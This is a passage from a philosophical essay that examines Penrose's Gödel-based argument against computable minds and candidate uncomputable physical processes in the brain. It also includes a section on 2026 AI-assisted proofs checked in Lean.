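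This answers Chalmers's derivation as it stands, but it doesn't establish Penrose's conclusion. Suppose a robot is *F*, and is certain that its methods are sound even when it only asserts P-sentences. It can follow the same six steps and conclude that it isn't *F*, which is false, so its certainty was misplaced. The argument therefore shows that a reasoner who can follow it can't be all three of computable, free from error and certain of being free from error. Penrose infers that mathematicians aren't computable, but it is at least as reasonable to infer that they can't be certain of their own soundness.

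Penrose finds that hard to accept because the point of a proof is to produce belief, and mathematicians do trust their methods. But people can be right to trust a method without being certain that it will never lead them to a false conclusion. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

### Mathematicians who make mistakes

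The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) thinks that, because of such errors, Penrose's first conclusion is correct but doesn't show that the mind isn't computable. In *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, he points out that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained a mistake that nobody published until 1890. If mathematicians aren't sound, an algorithm could still be as good as they are and just as fallible, even though no knowably sound algorithm captures their reasoning.

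McDermott also distinguishes two things that people call formal systems. One is the computer itself, whose states change according to exact rules. The other is the set of sentences it prints, which may or may not form a consistent theory. He imagines a program that answers any statement *P* with "*P* and not-*P*". The computer running it is never in two states at once, but everything it prints is a contradiction. So if somebody showed Ruth a program and convinced her that it described her reasoning, she would have no reason to conclude that everything it printed was true.

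To filter out errors, Penrose imagines a huge number of robot mathematicians and keeps only the unassailable assertions that most of them agree on. McDermott accepts that any procedure of this kind that was reliable within a set time would miss some truths, and he calls the proof ingenious. But applying the result to people would require simulating mathematicians together with their colleagues, teachers and surroundings, and then proving that no random event could ever lead the simulation into error, which nobody could be expected to do.

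Feferman found several errors in Penrose's own book too, including the claim that a certain statement about a system's consistency was a P-sentence. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors didn't by themselves undermine the argument. Penrose says that such errors are correctable, and that he is interested in what mathematicians could see in principle. He asks how people who were merely computers could strive towards an ideal that no computer can reach. But a computer can also check its proofs and correct some of its mistakes, which brings it closer to the ideal but doesn't guarantee that it has reached it.

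Chalmers doesn't want to rely on human error alone. If it were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, part of our arithmetical ability would depend on our being unsound, which Chalmers finds implausible. He is probably right that the objection about certainty is better. Past errors support that objection because they show that we can feel certain and still be wrong.

### Simulating the neurons of a mathematician

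Searle (1995) agrees with Penrose that the mind isn't a computer program, but rejects his argument from Gödel's theorem. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, he distinguishes an algorithm that a mathematician follows from one that describes what happens in the mathematician's brain. A simulation of a brain doesn't have to be a method for proving theorems, just as a simulation of the Brazilian economy isn't a set of instructions for getting rich in Brazil. The brain simulation should reproduce the mathematician's wrong answers as well as the right ones. So even if no theorem-proving algorithm matches what mathematicians know, a computer might still simulate their neurons.

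The distinction is important, but it doesn't by itself exempt the simulation from Gödel's theorem. *Between The Motion And The Act* (Maudlin, 1995) describes how to turn a simulated brain into a theorem prover. A computer simulates every particle in Penrose's brain and gives it questions as simulated sounds. If the simulated voice ever says it is unassailably convinced that some program will never stop, the computer prints "does not halt". These outputs are mathematical claims, and if they are sound, there is some program that never halts but for which the machine can't print that answer.

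But Penrose couldn't use that truth to show that he surpasses the machine, because he couldn't prove that the machine was sound. According to Maudlin, its program would have more lines of code than Penrose's brain has particles, and Penrose couldn't read it in a lifetime. He might have good evidence that the program matches his brain and infer that it is as sound as he is, but that would be an empirical inference, not a mathematical proof. Someone with a much larger brain might be able to check the program, but a program that simulated *that* brain would be larger still.

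Maudlin also objects that Penrose uses "computational" in two senses. The planets don't compute anything as they orbit the sun, but a computer can calculate their orbits. Likewise, even if mathematicians don't think by carrying out an algorithm, the physics of their brains could still be computable.

In places, Penrose seems to make the stronger claim that no computer could reliably match a mathematician's outward behaviour. Maudlin answers that a computer could produce any finite record of behaviour. A person could have only finitely many conversations, since nobody can follow a question that takes 100,000 years to pronounce. A computer could store a suitable answer for each point in each conversation, like Block's workbook.

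Penrose finds this unreasonable. The stored answers would take up exponentially more space than the person needs, and whoever wrote them would need the understanding that the computer was supposed to do without. He adds that observations of the solar system are also finite, yet physicists use them to support theories. These are good reasons not to believe that a mathematician is a table of answers, but Maudlin's argument requires only that such a table be possible. Because it is possible, no list of a person's answers could prove by itself that a computer couldn't have given them.

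Maudlin also imagines a super-mathematician who determines whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking each one. No Turing machine could complete this process, but one could print the same answer, "yes". Penrose could therefore be right that the brain does something uncomputable even if a computer could match everything that people say. To show this, he would need evidence about how the brain reaches its answers, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide any.

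### An argument against every oracle machine

Penrose's reasoning may also prove too much. Suppose the brain were an oracle machine, and so could compute more than any Turing machine. Copeland sorts such machines into orders. A first-order machine has an oracle for the halting problem of Turing machines. It can't solve the halting problem for first-order machines, for the same reason that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem for Turing machines, but a second-order machine can.

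| Machine | Halting problem its oracle solves | Halting problem it can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | No oracle | Turing machines |
| First-order | Turing machines | First-order machines |
| Second-order | First-order machines | Second-order machines |
| Third-order | Second-order machines | Third-order machines |

Copeland points out that Penrose's argument also applies to oracle machines of every order. If Ruth knew that a first-order machine's procedure was sound, she would know a truth that the procedure couldn't establish. If this is a reason to think that her mind isn't a Turing machine, it is an equally good reason to think that her mind isn't a first-order machine, or a machine of any higher order. Penrose noticed this in *Shadows of the Mind* and called the conclusion "rather alarming", because it suggests that the physics of the mind must go beyond every level of oracle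 machine.

Penrose responded by suggesting that human understanding might not be equivalent to any oracle machine and might still be unable to solve every halting problem. Copeland tries to make sense of this using problems of intermediate difficulty, which are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem. Logicians have shown that such problems exist. Perhaps computing the physics of the mind is exactly as hard as solving one of them. But machines with an oracle for such a problem can't solve the halting problem for machines of their own kind either, so the same argument rules them out.

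Someone could accept all this and look for physics that no oracle machine could match. That isn't contradictory, but there is a simpler explanation for why the argument can be repeated against each stronger machine. It works against any definite procedure, computable or not, as long as the reasoner knows the procedure is sound. We would expect this if Chalmers is right that the trouble comes from being certain of one's own soundness.

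### AI mathematics in 2026

Computers used to seem unable to do creative mathematics, which was a more ordinary reason than Gödel's theorem to doubt that they could match mathematicians. Feferman rejected Penrose's argument but shared this doubt. He thought that mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines couldn't share the understanding involved. Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding.

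Results from 2026 count heavily against that view. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) says that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) says that Alpöge chose the general approach, but that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

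Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model found a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of the central theorem. After such results, it is hard to maintain that computers can't do creative mathematics, unless "creative" is defined to require consciousness.

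AI models' proofs in Lean don't affect the step in Penrose's argument about knowable soundness. Lean's rules are a formal system, so Gödel's theorems apply to them, and they can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a famous problem could be solved within a system mathematicians already trust. Penrose's argument is about truths that a system can't prove, which people can supposedly recognise because they know the system is sound. Proving more theorems in Lean won't show whether people have that knowledge about a system that captures their own reasoning.

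The results do weaken Penrose's claim that a mathematical algorithm too complicated to understand is far-fetched. Claude does advanced mathematics, but nobody can reduce it to a short list of evidently sound axioms and rules. It also makes mistakes, which is why the Lean check matters. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments in the proof. The algorithm Penrose had in mind would have to be sound and able to prove everything that humans could in principle prove, so Claude isn't an example of it. Penrose could also say that Claude benefited from human insight by learning from the writings of mathematicians. But people can now build a program that finds deep proofs by methods they don't fully understand, which makes it less implausible that evolution did the same.

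## Physical processes that a Turing machine could not simulate

Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that something in the brain must be uncomputable. A critic of the simulability claim could also look in physics for a process that no Turing machine could simulate, and such processes may be possible in principle. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* describes a design that uses a huge, slowly rotating black hole. A computer runs a program forever, but its entire run is in an observer's past after one hour of the observer's time. If no signal has arrived by then, the observer knows that the program never stops. Physicists dispute whether the design could work, and a process in the brain would have to operate on a smaller scale.

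### Waves that become uncomputable

A continuous quantity is computable if one program can calculate it to within any chosen margin of error. A function of such quantities is computable if a program can do the same for its values, given accurate enough inputs. Copeland and Shagrir say that known physical laws mostly produce computable functions. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a well-known exception in 1981, when they proved that a wave can start in a computable state and later reach an uncomputable one.

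A simplified example shows how. Imagine a sound wave that starts at rest and looks the same in every direction from a central point, so that its initial strength *f*(*r*) depends only on the distance *r* from the centre. If the wave travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the strength at the centre at time *t* is

$$u(0,t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t),$$

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The slope matters because ripples from every direction reach the centre together. Now number all computer programs, and let *s<sub>p</sub>* be the number of steps that program *p* takes to stop, if it ever does. Near *r* = 1, give the wave one ripple for each program that stops:

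$$f(r)=\sum_{p\text{ stops}} 2^{-(p+s_p)}\,\sin\!\big(2^{s_p}(r-1)\big).$$

Programs that take longer to stop have smaller ripples. A computer can therefore find *f* to any accuracy by running the first *k* programs for *k* steps each, for a large enough *k*, and ignoring all the others. But the smaller ripples are also finer, so they are just as steep. Each program that stops adds 2<sup>−*p*</sup> to the slope at *r* = 1, however long it took. Since *f*(1) is 0, the strength at the centre at time 1 is

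$$u(0,1)=\sum_{p\text{ stops}} 2^{-p}.$$

In binary, this number has a 1 in place *p* if program *p* stops and a 0 if it doesn't. A program that computed it would solve the halting problem, so no program can compute it. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) proves a result of the same form, in which a wave with a computable starting state has an uncomputable strength at one point and time.

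The philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky, whom Copeland and Shagrir quote, gave two reasons why this doesn't refute the bold physical thesis. Such a complicated starting wave would be unlikely to arise naturally, and physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. He still thought the result showed that physical processes needn't preserve computability.

Nobody could use the wave as a computer either. In a mailing-list post, *non-computable waves* (2000), the mathematician Klaus Weihrauch considers three ways to try. An experimenter can't prepare the starting wave exactly, because that would mean getting infinitely many details right. Matching its strength more and more closely doesn't help, because a tiny ripple in the starting wave can make a large difference later. If the experimenter also matches the slopes more and more closely, the later waves do approach the right answer.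 But the slopes are uncomputable, so nobody could work out what to prepare.

The third attempt also shows how much the result depends on what counts as knowing the starting wave. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 1999) proved that a program given the slopes as well as the strengths can compute the later wave. The slopes of the starting wave were already uncomputable, and the wave's motion made a later strength uncomputable too.

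This makes the result a poor model for anything in the brain. If program 2 stops after 100 steps, its ripple has a height of about 2 × 10<sup>−31</sup> but still adds a quarter to the strength at the centre. The ripple's wavelength is about 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> times the distance it travels, which is too short for any tissue made of atoms to carry.

### Neural networks with exact weights

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proposed a system that looks more like a brain. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (1995), she describes a network whose neurons have continuous levels of activity. At each step, neuron *i* adds up the activities *x<sub>j</sub>* of the neurons and the external inputs *u<sub>j</sub>*, each multiplied by a weight:

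$$x_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\sum_j b_{ij}\,u_j(t)+c_i\Big).$$

The function σ changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves other values unchanged. If every weight is a rational number, the network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can compute every function from strings of 0s and 1s to 0 or 1 in exponential time, including the halting function.

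The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. A weight could be the number that the sound wave produced, whose binary digits record which programs stop. The network can read the digits by repeatedly doubling the number and removing the whole part, which is the next digit. The table shows this for 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, and for 0.66, which is slightly too small.

| Step | 0.6875, doubled | Digit | 0.66, doubled | Digit |
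|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

Martin Davis, in *Precision and Turing-computability*, objects that the weights are in effect inputs, so Siegelmann gets arbitrary outputs by allowing arbitrary inputs. His objection is fair, since storing the answers in a weight doesn't explain how they got there. But it doesn't prove that no brain has such a weight. A synapse could in principle have an uncomputable strength without anyone having put it there, although we would have no reason to expect its digits to encode anything useful.

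Siegelmann points out that a computation of *q* steps depends on only about the first *q* digits, so the network doesn't need infinite precision at any one time. But even this finite precision would be hard for a cell to achieve, because each doubling also doubles any error. An error of one part in a million becomes as large as the digit itself after about 20 steps.

Noise therefore removes the extra power. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove that any reasonable kind of continuous noise, however slight, reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, like Block's odd-and-even machine. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons, and it holds even if the weights are exact and the network has unlimited time. It requires only that the network's probability of giving the right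 answer exceed one half by some fixed margin. *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* adds that noise is everywhere in biological systems.

*Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's research group, describes one exception, a network that uses a biased coin. If the chance of heads is an uncomputable number, the network can estimate the number's digits by tossing the coin many times, and so compute things that no Turing machine can. But the rest of the network has to keep an exact count of an unlimited number of tosses. If its continuous neurons are also noisy, Maass and Orponen's theorem applies again.

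### Chaos

Repeated doubling is also a standard example of chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Predicting a chaotic system takes more data and computation, but it is still computable. A program can follow the doubling for 40 more steps if it is given 40 more binary digits of the starting number.

The best-known critics who rely on chaos accept this. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say their claim is that nobody can obtain the brain's equations and starting conditions, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable if these were known. Obtaining them would mean knowing the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and their surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never have general intelligence.

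Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases don't show what happens in one case over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average result grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 130 times the original stake, because a few players win enormous amounts, while a typical player has about half a percent of the stake left. A program that learns from averages could badly mispredict a typical player's result, but a few lines of code are enough to simulate the gamble. Non-ergodic behaviour is therefore a problem for learning from past data, not for simulation as such. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are much harder than this example, which may be true but would have to be shown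 for each system.

Even if nobody could ever measure a brain precisely enough to predict its behavior, the argument for machine consciousness might not need such a prediction. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, distinguishes simulating one particular brain from simulating a brain of the right type. Meteorologists can't say weeks ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that does the kinds of things hurricanes do. Similarly, a simulation of a particular woman might choose tea where she would have chosen coffee and then lead quite a different life, but it would still behave like a person.

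Simon adds that the same objection would apply to artificial neural networks, even though they run on computers. Without a particular network's exact weights, nobody can reproduce all of its decisions, because a slightly stronger connection could change one choice and then many later ones.

This seems to be a good answer to the objection from chaos. If one stray molecule had sent Anna's brain down a different path this morning, she would still have been conscious this afternoon. A simulation that departs from her actual path because of a similarly small difference is no worse a candidate for consciousness. The answer assumes that the simulation gets the general behaviour of brains right, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will ever have a good enough model for that. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* replies that they show only a practical impossibility, given present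 mathematics. The simulability claim is about what a Turing machine could do in principle, so a practical impossibility doesn't refute it.

### Randomness

Some physical processes, such as radioactive decay, may be genuinely random. In 1940, Church proved that no Turing machine can compute an infinite random sequence. If a program could print the sequence, somebody could use the program to predict every digit, so the sequence wouldn't be random. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if a physical system can go on producing random digits without limit, though they regard it as an open question whether any can.

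But the random events in one lifetime can't make a brain uncomputable, because a program can contain any finite list of them, just as it could contain Maudlin's finite record of a person's answers. Nobody could write the list in advance, though, so a simulation that had to match every random event would face the same problem as one that had to track Anna through chaos.

A more useful simulation would give each event the right probability. If a synapse has a 30% chance of releasing its chemicals, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and simulate a release if the number is below 0.3. Most programs use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed rule and only look random. If these aren't good enough, engineers can connect the computer to a source of real physical randomness.

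A computer with a source of random numbers is, strictly speaking, more than a Turing machine, but not much more. If a machine that tosses a fair coin gives the right answer to a question more than half the time, an ordinary computer can find the answer too, by working through every possible series of tosses and adding up the probabilities. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* likewise notes that probabilistic Turing machines inherit the limits of ordinary ones. The first premise of the argument for machine consciousness therefore needs a small change, from "a Turing machine" to "a Turing machine with a source of random numbers". A critic who thinks this change matters would have to explain why a brain's random events contribute to experience when a computer's don't.

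### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose wanted a process that is neither computable nor merely random. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help to give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. They proposed that the proteins in these tubes can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two different arrangements. In ordinary quantum mechanics, when someone measures a superposition, only one arrangement appears, at random. Penrose thinks that gravity also makes superpositions collapse by themselves, after a time of about

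$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and *E<sub>G</sub>* measures how much the two arrangements differ in their gravity. A superposition with an *E<sub>G</sub>* of 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules would last about 25 ms. According to the theory, each collapse in the brain is a moment of experience, and its outcome follows no computable rule.

Superpositions are fragile because contact with nearby particles makes them behave like ordinary states, a process called decoherence. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would happen in a brain far too quickly for Penrose and Hameroff's theory to work. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński answered in 2002 that he had modelled a disturbance travelling along the microtubule instead of what the theory proposes, proteins in two shapes at once. They also objected that his formula makes superpositions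 last longer at higher temperatures, the reverse of what physicists observe.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence in a neuron (Tegmark) | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| The same, with shielding | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| Activity of neurons | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |

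The reply gives reason to distrust Tegmark's exact figures, but the corrected times are still at least ten times too short. To make up the difference, Hagan and colleagues rely on shielding from charged particles and ordered water around the microtubules, but nobody has shown that living cells protect a superposition in this way.

Later experiments have given the theory some indirect support. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that rats took about a minute longer to become unresponsive under an anaesthetic if they had been given a drug that binds to microtubules. This suggests that anaesthetics may act partly on microtubules, but they could do this without any superposition. In the same year, Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of a light-absorbing molecule in microtubules respond collectively to ultraviolet light. This shows that a quantum effect can occur in a warm protein structure,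 though on a much shorter timescale than the theory needs. Evidence against the theory comes from an underground experiment in Italy, in which Donadi and colleagues looked for the faint radiation that one simple model of gravitational collapse predicts. In 2021 they reported that they hadn't found it, which ruled out that model but not every version of Penrose's idea.

None of these experiments tested whether the outcome of a collapse is uncomputable. Even a convincing demonstration of long-lived superpositions in neurons would not settle this, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. For example, Weihrauch reports a proof by Ning Zhong that a program can compute how a single particle's quantum state changes over time. Penrose's view depends on new physics, and there is little reason apart from the argument from Gödel's theorem to expect the new physics to be uncomputable.

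### Computable but too expensive

The exponential cost of simulating quantum systems could put a brain out of an ordinary computer's reach without making it uncomputable. To describe *n* particles that each have two possible states, a straightforward simulation stores one number for each of their 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. At 16 bytes per number, the memory needed grows like this:

| Particles | Numbers to store | Memory |
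|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 18 million gigabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> gigabytes |

A Turing machine has unlimited tape, so it could manage all four. Engineers could also use a quantum computer, whose parts can be in superposition. It can simulate many quantum systems much faster, though it can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. The physicist David Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer in 1985 partly for such simulations.

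A critic therefore doesn't need to claim that the brain is uncomputable to argue that nobody will ever build a conscious computer. That conclusion would be significant, but much weaker than uncomputability, since it concerns the limits of hardware. The argument fails if decoherence is as fast as Tegmark calculated, because neurons then behave like ordinary chemical systems and a simulation doesn't have to track delicate quantum states.

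### Whether uncomputable physics would explain experience

Even if the brain does contain an uncomputable process, Chalmers doubts that this would help to explain consciousness. Penrose finds it hard to see how computation could produce an inner life. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see how a quantum process in a microtubule could.

The distinction he applied to Penrose's four viewpoints, between simulating us, bringing about consciousness and explaining it, makes the point clearer. For each of these, computation might be enough, or it might take physics beyond computation, or even physics might not be enough. This gives 27 possible positions, a few of which have well-known defenders:

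| | To simulate us | To bring about consciousness | To explain consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Computation | Computation | Computation |
| Searle (perhaps) | Computation | Physics | Physics |
| Penrose | Physics | Physics | Physics |
| Chalmers | Computation | Computation | More than physics |

Penrose's arguments about mathematicians concern the first column, and someone could accept all of them without knowing how to fill in the third.

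Penrose can fairly reply that he doesn't have to explain experience to reject the simulability claim. If the brain processes that matter for the mind are uncomputable, no Turing machine can simulate them, whether or not anyone understands how they produce experience. But the process does have to matter for the mind, and an uncomputable process in the brain might have as little to do with consciousness as the brain's weight does. If people lost consciousness whenever the process stopped, that would be evidence that consciousness depends on the process, but not that it depends on the process being uncomputable.

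It is also unclear why uncomputability should matter to consciousness. The process may matter because of the values it gives, as an oracle's values matter to the rest of an oracle machine. Then, as Copeland argued, functionalism survives, and an artificial device that gave the same values should work equally well. Or the process may matter because of the kind of physical process it is. In that case, a computable process of the same kind might also produce experience, and a simulation of it might not. The critic would then have a reason to deny that simulated brains are conscious even if everything in the brain were computable.
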